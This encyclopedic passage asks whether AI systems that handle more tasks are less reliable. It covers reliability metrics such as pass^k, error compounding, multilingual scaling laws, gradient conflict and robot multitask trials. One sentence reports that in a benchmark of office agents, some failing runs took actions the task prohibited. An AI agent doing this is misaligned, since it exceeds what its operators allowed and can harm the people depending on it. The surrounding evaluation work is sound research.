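# Does widening the range of tasks an AI system handles make it less reliable?

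## What do task scope and reliability mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of tasks they handle. A spam filter only sorts email. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, translate contracts, answer tax questions and, with the right additional software, book flights. For decades engineers mostly built a separate model for each job, but much of the industry now builds one model for many. A natural worry is that a system that handles many tasks does each of them less reliably than a system that handles few.

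Whether handling a wider range of tasks makes an AI system less reliable depends on what counts as one of its tasks and what "reliable" means. People who argue about this often mean different things by both terms.

### Training breadth and deployed scope

An AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Language models are trained in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a huge, mixed collection of text, from which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Pretraining has no list of tasks. The model learns to translate because the text contains translations, and to program because the text contains programs. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model, either on a smaller set of chosen examples or by rewarding successful attempts at some kind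 of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 30 writers, calls such later steps "post-training" and attributes a growing share of recent improvement to them.

A generalist is one model or system that people use for many tasks without training it separately for each. A specialist from scratch has learned only from data for its one task or field. A fine-tuned specialist began as a broadly trained model and was then trained further on one task or field. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) made something close to a fine-tuned specialist by further training Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that anyone can download, on office workflows such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims. Its average success on their test of 507 such workflows rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. That gain isn't evidence against broad training,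 because the improved model had the broad training too.

Learning one task can also change how well a model does another. Training on Spanish may improve a model's Portuguese, which is called positive transfer. Learning a task can also make a model worse at another, which is called negative transfer, or interference. This can happen when the two tasks require different changes to the same parameters. Both kinds of transfer are effects of training breadth, the number and variety of tasks a model learned from.

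Deployed scope, as distinct from training breadth, is the set of tasks, tools and conditions in which an operator lets a system act. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested general language models, trained on text about practically everything, as service agents for a fictional online shop. The models had fifteen software tools and a written policy, and could answer questions, change a customer's address, and cancel, modify, return or exchange orders. If an operator removed every tool except those for refund requests, the model's deployed scope would shrink to one task while its training breadth stayed the same.

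The shop's software blocked some actions, such as paying with a method missing from the customer's profile. Other rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before a return, appeared only in the written policy, and a model could break them. When written instructions set a model's scope, that scope depends on how reliably the model follows them.

Only testing can establish how many tasks a system does dependably, since neither training breadth nor deployed scope gives that number. When Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 68.6% of attempts at retail work and 8.3% of attempts at car insurance work, yet a company could deploy it for both at the same time.

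A system's scope includes the conditions it operates in as well as the tasks it handles. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that they designed the system for. If a car learned to drive in Phoenix and is then used in snow, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Widening the scope often causes such a shift. An unannounced change can also cause one while the scope stays the same, such as when a shop's database starts writing dates in a new format.

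The number of tasks a system handles depends on how finely one divides the work. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) concede this in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, where they measure a system's generality by how many tasks outside users can ask it to perform, which is close to deployed scope. If a language model translates messages on a social media site, its use might be counted as "social media", "translation" or merely "next-token prediction". The imaginary shop's tasks could likewise be counted as one (customer service), half a dozen (cancel, modify, return and so on) or 115, the number of test cases that Yao and colleagues wrote for it. No division is the correct one, so saying that a system "does 100 tasks" means little by itself, and comparing two systems requires the same task list for both.

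### More than a success rate

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition assumes a known range of demands. An AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, usually has no such range because it may encounter any web page or request. The paper divides reliability into four properties that can be measured without one.

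Consistency means that the same request under the same conditions gets the same result. An airline's AI agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two.

Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should matter little. For example, a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a database might return its columns in a new order, or a tool might time out and need a second try.

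Predictability is how well a system's stated confidence tracks its success, so that people know which outputs to check. A code reviewer that reports 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time will delay a lot of good code. Systems can also be underconfident. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports one set of runs on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, where the pass rate was 93% but the mean stated confidence was 32.1%.

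The remaining property is bounded severity, a limit on how much damage the system does when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues call this safety in a narrow sense. Two file-management agents may both succeed 80% of the time, but one fails by misnaming folders and the other by deleting them. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless outcomes. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as office colleagues, found 32 tasks that its best agent completed on some runs but not on all. In half of these tasks, a failing run included an action the task prohibited.

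Changing a system's scope can affect one of these properties without affecting another. Suppose an agent that used to explain refund rules can now issue refunds too. It may be right as often as before, but its worst mistake is now much more expensive.

### Succeeding every time

Per-task reliability is how dependably a system does one given task, as opposed to its average over all its tasks. The usual measure of this consistency is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced. It is the probability that a system succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, and attempts are independent, then pass^k for that task is p^k. Testers then average pass^k over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. It suits programming, where an automatic check can pick out the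 good attempt. It doesn't suit tasks like issuing refunds, where a failed attempt harms the customer even if other attempts would have succeeded.

Two agents can both average 80% on the same five tasks but differ in reliability. A steady agent always succeeds at four of the tasks and always fails at the fifth, so its pass^5 (the average chance of succeeding at a task on all five attempts) is 80%. An erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The erratic agent scores higher on pass@5 (the average chance of at least one success in five attempts), at 99.97% compared with 80%. The steady agent is much easier to use, because it never fails once its operator has found and removed the bad task. Removing tasks doesn't make the erratic agent more reliable, because it fails equally often on all of them.

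Real models come in such pairs. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 workflows 20 times, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 finished about a point apart on average success:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks passed all 20 times | 231 | 68 |
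| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |

At its best, Kimi-K3 can do far more of the work than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra has more than three times as many tasks that it passed every time. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes, passing every one of a limited number of attempts does not establish that the true probability of success is one.

The pattern holds across larger groups of models. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 software tasks. The best and worst models were seven points apart in the share of tasks they completed at least once, but 44 points apart in the share they completed all five times.

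*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) extends pass^k to measure some robustness as well. Its 544 easy questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets full marks for a family only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The questions are not a fair sample of ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already answered wrong. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right.

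### Errors over many steps

The chance of completing a job falls as the number of steps grows, by the same arithmetic that lowers pass^k over repeated attempts. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and no mistake is later repaired, a job of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 0.99 per step, a job of 20 steps succeeds about 82% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the point where the chance drops below one half.

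The same formula shows that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for length: a model with per-step accuracy p can complete roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate falls to s. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. The same improvement would look negligible on a benchmark of single steps.

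Some real systems do worse than the formula predicts, and others do better. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on each new step. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Wan and colleagues found the opposite departure when they tested models on chains of up to 20 dependent requests to software services. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's record on single requests would predict about 35% success on the longest chains, but it achieved 72.7%. Part of the difference is an artefact, because the grading did not check every intermediate step. Wan and colleagues think part of it is real, because a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest. *The Horizon Gap* (2026),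 a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an established law, which seems about right.

Jobs that span a wide range of tasks are often long, and length alone can lower the success rate. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of a job made of four repairs, each with an 80% chance of success. Even if combining the repairs adds no difficulty, the whole job succeeds only about 41% of the time. So when a system does worse on large mixed assignments than on small ones, the cause may be the number of steps, harder steps, or the accumulated work and errors from earlier steps, rather than the variety of tasks.

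### When the average falls and no task gets worse

Suppose a system does ten tasks at 99% each, and its developers then add ten harder tasks, which it does at 80%. Its average falls from 99% to 89.5%, even though it does the original tasks as well as before. This composition effect can make a wider system look less reliable when only the mix of tasks has changed. Claude Opus 5 averages 80.7% on Li and colleagues' retail workflows and 66.5% across all five of their business fields, but the lower overall average doesn't matter to a retailer who uses it only for retail.

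At 100 requests per task, the wider system fails 210 times where the narrower one failed 10 times, and whoever runs it has to deal with the extra failures. Whether widening the system is still worthwhile depends on who or what handled the harder requests before. But this is not a trade-off between scope and reliability in the sense that matters here, because adding the new tasks did not make the system worse at the old ones.

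The average can also hide a real trade-off. If a system's reliability falls from 90% to 85% on each of ten tasks, but it gains ten easy new tasks at 99%, its average rises to 92%. Evidence of a trade-off has to come from per-task reliability on a fixed list of tasks.

### Three fair comparisons

Even with the list fixed, the result depends on what one varies. A test of training breadth needs two models of the same size, trained with the same computing power and the same total amount of data. One learns few tasks, the other learns many, and both are tested on the tasks they share. Fixing the total amount of data means that the broader model sees fewer examples of each task. If each added task brings its own data instead, the broader model gets more training and may do better only for that reason.

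A test of deployed scope keeps the model the same and changes what its operator lets it do. For example, one copy has tools only for refunds, while another also has tools for bookings, passwords and payroll. The tester scores both on refunds.

Buyers usually face a different choice, between a generalist and a fine-tuned specialist, and the fair way to compare them is to test both on the buyer's own tasks. Both have had broad pretraining, often the same pretraining, so any difference in their results mostly reflects the last stage of training.

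These comparisons can give different results. Broad training might make a model better at refunds through positive transfer, while a long list of tools makes the same model pick the wrong one more often. A fine-tuned specialist might beat the generalist at refunds even if most of its skill came from broad training before the fine-tuning. Evidence that an agent works better with fewer tools therefore doesn't show that its developers should have trained it more narrowly. A large general model's win over a small specialist also doesn't settle whether to give the general model payroll tools.

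## Does training one model on more tasks make it worse at each?

A model that learns many tasks has to do them all with the same parameters. If its size and total training data stay fixed, adding tasks usually makes it somewhat worse at those that already had plenty of data. Tasks with little data often improve, because some of what the model learns from the other tasks helps with them too. Developers seldom keep size and data fixed, though, and a larger model trained on more data can make up the loss.

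### How tasks compete and how they help

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. At each step, the training software computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The software then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With several tasks, it adds their gradients and uses the sum to adjust the parameters.

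Two tasks conflict when a step that helps one hurts the other. If θ stands for the parameters and L_j and L_k for the losses on tasks j and k, their gradients conflict when the inner product is negative:

⟨∇L_j(θ), ∇L_k(θ)⟩ < 0

The inner product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (4, 0) for translation and (−1, 1) for programming. The inner product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. Lowering the first parameter improves translation but worsens programming. Training on both tasks moves the parameters against the sum of the gradients, (3, 1). The inner product of this sum with the programming gradient is −2, so a small step makes the model better at translation and worse at programming.

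Some of these conflicts do no harm. If the programming gradient were (−1, 3), its inner product with the translation gradient would still be −4, but a gradient descent step on the total loss would lower both losses. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) therefore count a conflict only when the gradient of task k opposes the gradient of the total loss L, that is, when ⟨∇L(θ), ∇L_k(θ)⟩ < 0.

Limited capacity restricts the best result training can reach, whereas a gradient conflict affects a single step, and later steps may undo the damage. A large model may have a parameter setting that lets it do two tasks as well as two separate models would. A small model may have no such setting, in which case it will do at least one of the tasks worse than a separate model would.

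Tasks also compete for data, even when the total isn't fixed. If developers use all the data available for each task, the tasks with the most data dominate the sum of gradients. Developers can correct for this by showing the model rare tasks more often, but then it sees the same few examples repeatedly and fewer examples from the common tasks.

On the other side is shared structure. Much of what a model learns from Spanish verbs also applies to Portuguese verbs, so Spanish text serves as extra, lower-grade Portuguese data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put this into a formula for the effective amount of data in a target language. Leaving out a correction for repeated text, it is

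D_eff = D_t + Σ τ_i·D_i + τ_other·D_other

Here D_t is the amount of text in the target language, D_i is the amount in each of a few languages that make up much of the mixture, and D_other is the amount in all the rest. The weights τ measure how much a unit of text in another language helps compared with a unit in the target language. If τ is 0.2 for Spanish, ten billion words of Spanish help with Portuguese as much as two billion words of Portuguese.

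### Do gradients conflict in practice?

In large language models, conflicts between whole tasks seem to be rare during pretraining. Li, Deng and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on six languages and one with 750 million parameters on six kinds of English text. They tracked the cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). It seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between kinds of English text. An existing method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient did about as well as plain mixing, since there was little to remove. Models trained on all six kinds of text also beat models trained on one. The researchers note that conflicts are common in small language models and in computer vision.

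However, an average over the whole model can hide conflicts in its parts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examines joint training on maths and question answering by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. The cosine for the full model stayed near zero, but the two tasks conflicted consistently in some modules and reinforced each other in others. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports conflicts between chat and maths that limited what a model gained from simply mixing the two. Both papers concern fine-tuning, so they don't contradict the pretraining result, but they make a near-zero cosine weaker evidence that tasks don't conflict.

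Whether fine-tuning on several tasks does harm depends heavily on whether the tasks are taught together or one after another. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on maths, science, logic and programming. Training it to imitate example answers for just one task raised accuracy on that task by 4.0 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 5.1. The worst case was science training, which cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 10%. Imitation training on the four tasks one after another left logic at 9%. Imitation training on all four mixed together raised accuracy on every task, though only the gain in science was clearly larger than the measurement error.

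So the damage came from training on narrow tasks in sequence without anything to preserve earlier skills. Mixing the tasks prevented it. Reinforcement learning on one task instead raised accuracy by 6.8 points on that task and 2.3 points on the untrained ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to much smaller parameter changes, which pointed in nearly unrelated directions for different tasks. The study tested only one small model. The explanation relies on cosine similarities computed across the whole model, but the accuracy figures don't depend on that explanation.

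### What it costs to add languages

Researchers can best measure the effect of training breadth with languages, because there are hundreds of them and the same test, predicting the next word, applies to each. They have long observed that a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as it is trained on more of them, which they call the curse of multilinguality.

Longpre and colleagues measured it in the largest study of its kind, with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of the number of languages, they trained models on mixtures of up to 50, with equal amounts of text from each. The loss on any one language fitted this law:

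L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss on one language, and K is the number of languages the model learns. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text in that one language, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). L∞ is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and the last term is the loss due to limited data, which shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are constants that set how large these two terms are and how quickly they shrink.

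Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of breadth with two exponents, φ and ψ. They found φ = 0.11, and the positive value means that each added language makes the model's limited size hurt performance more. They also found ψ = −0.04, which means that each added language reduces the amount of text the others need, an effect called positive transfer. Both effects are mild. Going from one language to four multiplies the size term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and the data term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95.

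That calculation gives every language as much text as before. The stricter test fixes the total amount of text, so four languages get a quarter of it each. The published figures imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15, so the data term also rises by about 16%. A model that learns four times as many languages with the same size and total data therefore has about 16% more loss above the floor in each language, which is a real but modest decline in performance.

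To avoid the cost, developers have to enlarge the budget. Suppose a model handles ten languages and its developers want forty, with no language getting worse. The cheapest way is to restore each term of the law to its old value. For the size term, the new number of parameters N′ has to satisfy

A·(4K)^φ / N′^α = A·K^φ / N^α, so N′ = 4^(φ/α)·N ≈ 1.4·N

By the same reasoning, each language needs 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.685, times as much data as before, a drop of about 32%. With four times as many languages, the total data grows to 4 × 0.685, or 2.74, times its old size. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows to 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8, times what it was.

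Training four separate models for ten languages each would take 4 times the original computing, so the single broad model saves only about 4% in training. It also takes more computing to run, because it is 1.4 times the original's size. By the usual approximation, using a model takes a third as much computing per token as training it. On that basis, the extra computing would cancel the saving once the broad model had processed slightly more text than the original ten-language model was trained on. The broad model does take up much less memory, at 1.4 times the original size against 4 times for the four models together. For languages of equal standing, then, the choice between one model and four depends mostly on factors other than the computing needed for training.

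The law describes loss, which doesn't measure how often a model succeeds at a task or whether it succeeds every time. In the *PiKE* experiments, a 750-million-parameter model predicted text better when trained with plain mixing than with adaptive mixing, but it answered more test questions correctly with adaptive mixing (47.6% versus 46.4%). None of the language studies measured pass^k, so they can't show whether training on more tasks makes a model more erratic.

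### Which languages help each other?

The law treats all languages alike, but some combinations work much better than others. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on a single language, and another on an even mix of that language and a second one. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the mixed model should need twice as much text in total to reach the same loss. Needing less text indicates positive transfer, and needing more indicates interference.

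Longpre and colleagues studied how training a model on one language affects its performance in another. On average, adding a second language hurt performance slightly, even when the two shared a script. Some combinations did help. Training on any of Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese improved performance in the others, as did pairing Swedish with Norwegian, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto, which have far less text, had negative transfer with every other language in the study. A shared script mattered more than a shared language family, and a benefit in one direction did not predict a benefit in the other. Only some pairs were measured directly and the rest were estimated from fine-tuning runs, so individual scores deserve some caution. Interference shrank towards zero as models grew, which suggests that much of it comes from limited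 model size.

They also tested how much training a new single-language model needs before it outperforms a multilingual model adapted to the same language. They took two-billion-parameter models already trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages and trained them further on one language, then compared them with new models of the same size trained only on that language. The multilingual models did better for training budgets below 144 billion tokens, and the new models did better above 283 billion. Between those budgets, the result depended on the language. The budgets exclude the original trillion tokens, which is reasonable for a developer who can download the multilingual model for free.

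Few languages have enough text to reach the crossover. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 363 billion of French, but only 7.9 billion of Hindi. A model trained only on Hindi would have to go through the same text about 18 times to reach even 144 billion tokens, and a model learns less from text with each repetition. Broad training substitutes for data that a task lacks, so it helps less as the task's own data grows.

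### Is it the number of tasks or their share of the data?

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested far more languages and found almost no curse of multilinguality. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each of these languages had a share proportional to its available text, the English loss was 2.678 both with 25 other languages and with 400. When rare languages had a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, or about 1%.

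This is compatible with the law from *ATLAS*, because the two studies added languages in different ways. The mixtures behind that law gave every language the same amount of text. In proportional mixing, the 400th language has so little text that it hardly affects the others. Foroutan and colleagues also varied the amount of English alongside 29 other languages. When the total amount of text was fixed, performance on the other languages fell once English made up more than about 40% of it. When the other languages kept a fixed 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, performance on them held steady even with English at 60%. Much of the apparent harm from breadth therefore comes from having less data for each language.

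There is a further loss, at least for very small models. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, 2026) studied the task of turning spellings such as "tmrw" into "tomorrow". The model had 1.49 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the two billion in the comparisons above, and no pretraining. Rahbar trained it 390 times, on every number of datasets from one to twelve, each in a different language or mix of two languages. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than leaving the text alone.

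The average score on ten of the datasets was 0.312 for a model trained on one language and 0.316 with two. It fell to 0.191 with all twelve, about 40% below the peak, even though the total amount of data grew. When Rahbar held the total fixed, the fall was about 52%. The score on English dropped from 0.384 with English alone to 0.088 with the full mixture.

Spanish and Italian, which had the fewest examples of words that needed changing (roughly 550 and 920), showed the opposite pattern. The model did more harm than good on both however many languages it learned, but it did the most harm when it learned each one alone. As with the larger models, a task with very little data of its own benefited from being trained alongside others.

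The experiment doesn't show that the model ran out of parameters. Rahbar notes that the weaker scores could also come from interference or from less training on each language. The shorter training may matter a good deal, because no run went beyond 8,000 steps, which is enough for about 58 passes over the English data but only about seven over all twelve datasets. A twelve-language model trained for longer might have lost less.

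### A steady average can hide losses

A mixture of experts adds capacity to a model without increasing the computation needed for each output. Many of the model's layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small router sends each token to one or a few of them, so the model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether a mixture-of-experts design reduces the harm from adding languages. They went from 12 languages to 200 without changing the amount of text in each of the original 12. The average loss on those 12 rose by 0.0796 in ordinary models and by 0.0135 in models with 32 experts, an 83% smaller increase. In two repeats at one model size, with different random starting points, the increase was 83% and 66% smaller. In the largest models, which used 590 million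 parameters per token, training on 200 languages helped performance on the original 12 early in training and hurt it only later, once the models had seen more text in each of them.

Dag and colleagues' other result matters more for per-task reliability. They expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and increased the computing until the average loss on the original 50 returned to its starting level, which took 1.92 times the original computing. A developer who watched only the average would have stopped there, with 32 of the 50 languages still worse than before and gains in the other 18 making up for them. Matching or beating the old loss in all 50 languages took 2.32 times the original computing.

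These are all measurements of particular models, and they leave open whether there is a deeper reason why a model can't hold many languages. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that, in one respect, there is no such reason. Language models represent words as embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Bafna and colleagues asked how long the lists must be for a good multilingual arrangement. A good arrangement had to rank the similarities between words in the same order in every language, and place "dog" closer to the German "Hund" than to any word for a different concept.

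The proof builds such an arrangement by attaching a short code for the language to a list of numbers for the concept, which is the same in all languages. Only the codes have to get longer as languages are added. The number of distinguishable codes grows exponentially with their length, so the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra numbers are enough for all 7,000 or so languages.

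The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may still fail to find it. The proof covers only the arrangement of meanings, not grammar, spelling or anything else a model has to store about a language. It also relies on every language expressing the same concepts. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the curse comes from real data and training conditions, which is plausible for languages, but the argument wouldn't carry over to tasks that have no concepts in common.

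### Does the no-free-lunch theorem favour specialists?

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, that a system that handles both protein folding and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at protein folding. They rely partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem.

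A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a learner knows the colours of six out of eight objects, each of which is red or blue. The other two could be red-red, red-blue, blue-red or blue-blue. If all four combinations are equally likely whatever the first six were, any method of guessing gets one of the two right on average. A method that does better on some combinations does worse on others. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives the general version, that every learner has tasks on which it fails while other learners succeed.

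The argument is weak because it assumes that all worlds are equally likely. In most of them, the known colours have nothing to do with the unknown ones, so no method could learn anything, but real problems have patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this difference precise using compression. Data drawn evenly from all possibilities can almost never be compressed, because it contains no regularities, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. Neural networks also tend towards simple, compressible solutions, so a single kind of network can suit a wide range of real problems.

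The theorem applies to specialised methods as much as to general ones, since a method used for only one task also needs assumptions that suit that task. The same assumptions may suit thousands of related tasks. The theorem does rule out general intelligence defined as excelling at every computable problem, which is one of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues attack. But nobody is trying to sell a system that does that, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a translation model will get worse when it also learns to summarise.

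Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't need the theorem. Resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks can devote more to each than a system that spreads the same resources over many. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, each task's share goes to zero. This is correct when resources are fixed and the tasks are unrelated, and the 16% penalty for languages is an example of the effect.

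The argument is weaker when tasks are related, because they can share resources instead of dividing them. If languages shared nothing, quadrupling their number would require at least four times as much text, but it required only 2.74 times as much. How much a specialist gains from concentrating on one task therefore depends on how much training on the other tasks would have helped. Training on Spanish helps a lot with Portuguese, but training on proteins may barely help with laundry.

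Goldfeder and colleagues also read mixtures of experts as a concession to specialisation, since these models send different inputs to different parts. The results of Dag and colleagues partly support this reading, because separate capacity did reduce the performance lost to breadth. But the specialised parts belong to one broadly trained model. Earlier work that Dag and colleagues cite found that such models separate languages in their first and last layers and share the middle layers across languages. These findings are a reason to divide labour within a broad model, but they don't settle whether to build separate systems. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend that systems acquire general knowledge first and then adapt quickly to particular tasks, which is close to how developers make fine-tuned specialists.

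### Stein's paradox

El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialised systems, but they also present what they consider the best statistical argument against their view. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that someone estimating three or more quantities can do better by pooling the data, even if the quantities are unrelated.

Suppose there are k quantities with unknown true values, and a single noisy measurement x_i of each. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The James–Stein estimate shrinks all of them towards zero by a common factor:

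estimate_i = (1 − (k − 2)·σ² / Σ x_j²) · x_i

The sum includes every measurement, so each estimate depends on all the data. If k is at least 3, the expected total squared error is lower than with separate estimates, whatever the true values are.

If four quantities have true values of 0, 0, 0 and 3, with σ² = 1, their measurements might come out as 1, −1, 1 and 3. The squares of these measurements add up to 12, so the factor is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83, and the estimates become 0.83, −0.83, 0.83 and 2.5. Pooling reduces the total squared error from 3 to about 2.33, but the fourth estimate is now off by 0.5, although its measurement was exactly right.

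That wasn't just an unlucky draw. Averaged over all the measurements that could have occurred, the expected errors for this example are:

| True value | Squared error, separate estimates | Squared error, James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Total | 4.00 | 3.56 |

Pooling lowers the total by 11% and raises the error on the unusual quantity by 46%.

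El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise two other objections. The paradox does not account for how much computing is needed, and a general estimator may need far more than the specialised ones. It also assumes that all the data is safe to learn from, but a malicious contributor to one part of a pooled dataset can corrupt the results for the rest. Both objections are fair, but they would matter less with ample computing and clean data, while the gains would still be uneven. A neural network is far more flexible than a single shrinking factor, and with enough capacity it can treat an unusual task separately. Still, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total, and someone who depends on the fourth quantity would do better to estimate it alone.

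## Are robots that do many tasks less reliable than robots trained for one?

Broad training followed by fine-tuning on one task usually produces a more reliable robot than training on that task alone, especially when the lighting or the objects differ from those in training. Robots that use one broad model without fine-tuning it for each task have mostly done as well as single-task robots or somewhat worse. In 2026, one company reported that its broad model matched its own earlier specialist models.

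With languages, broad training helped most where a task had little data of its own. Nearly every robot task has little data, because people have to record it on purpose, often by steering a robot through the same task hundreds of times, while language models can learn from text that already exists. Robot studies also count successes and failures at whole tasks, which is a closer measure of per-task reliability than the loss figures for languages.

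Most of the robots in these studies learn by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely while software records the camera images and joint positions along with the movements the person chose. Developers use these recordings, called demonstrations, to train a policy, a model that takes in the current images and joint positions and outputs the next movements. A policy for many tasks also needs an instruction that specifies which task to do.

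### The Toyota trial

The most careful comparison so far is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute. The team trained a broad policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The institute recorded about 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from public datasets. The team then fine-tuned copies of the broad policy on single tasks and compared them with specialists it had trained from scratch, using the same architecture and the same demonstrations of each task.

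The testers didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order. Before each attempt on a real robot, the tester lined up the objects with a reference image so every policy faced the same starting arrangement. The team ran over 47,000 simulated attempts and 1,800 real ones, with 50 real attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition.

Even 50 attempts leave a lot of noise. If two policies each succeed about half the time, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size, so "no clear difference" doesn't mean two policies are equally reliable. The team warns that many robotics papers use fewer attempts and so may be reporting noise.

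On 16 simulated tasks from its training set, the broad policy without fine-tuning did about as well as the specialists trained from scratch. On real robots, it did worse than the specialists overall in normal conditions and on a robot station that had supplied no demonstrations of the task, and matched them only when testers swapped in unfamiliar objects. In eight comparisons on individual real-robot tasks, it was clearly worse in three and clearly better in none.

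The Toyota team suspects that poor understanding of instructions was part of the problem, since the broad policy used a small language model to process them. In one experiment, the policy did the wrong task more often after the team removed the motionless moments at the start of some demonstrations. A specialist trained from scratch can't make that mistake, because it has learned only one task. This drawback of breadth has little to do with how well the policy controls the arms, and a better language model might remove much of it. The team reports promising early signs from prototypes with larger language models.

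The fine-tuned policies did better than the specialists trained from scratch in every overall comparison, both simulated and real. The advantage was clearest under distribution shift, when the team changed the lighting, camera positions, colours and textures in the simulation. The table counts the simulated tasks on which each policy was clearly better or worse than a specialist trained from scratch.

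| Policy and conditions | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad policy, normal conditions | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Broad policy, changed conditions | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned policy, normal conditions | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned policy, changed conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |

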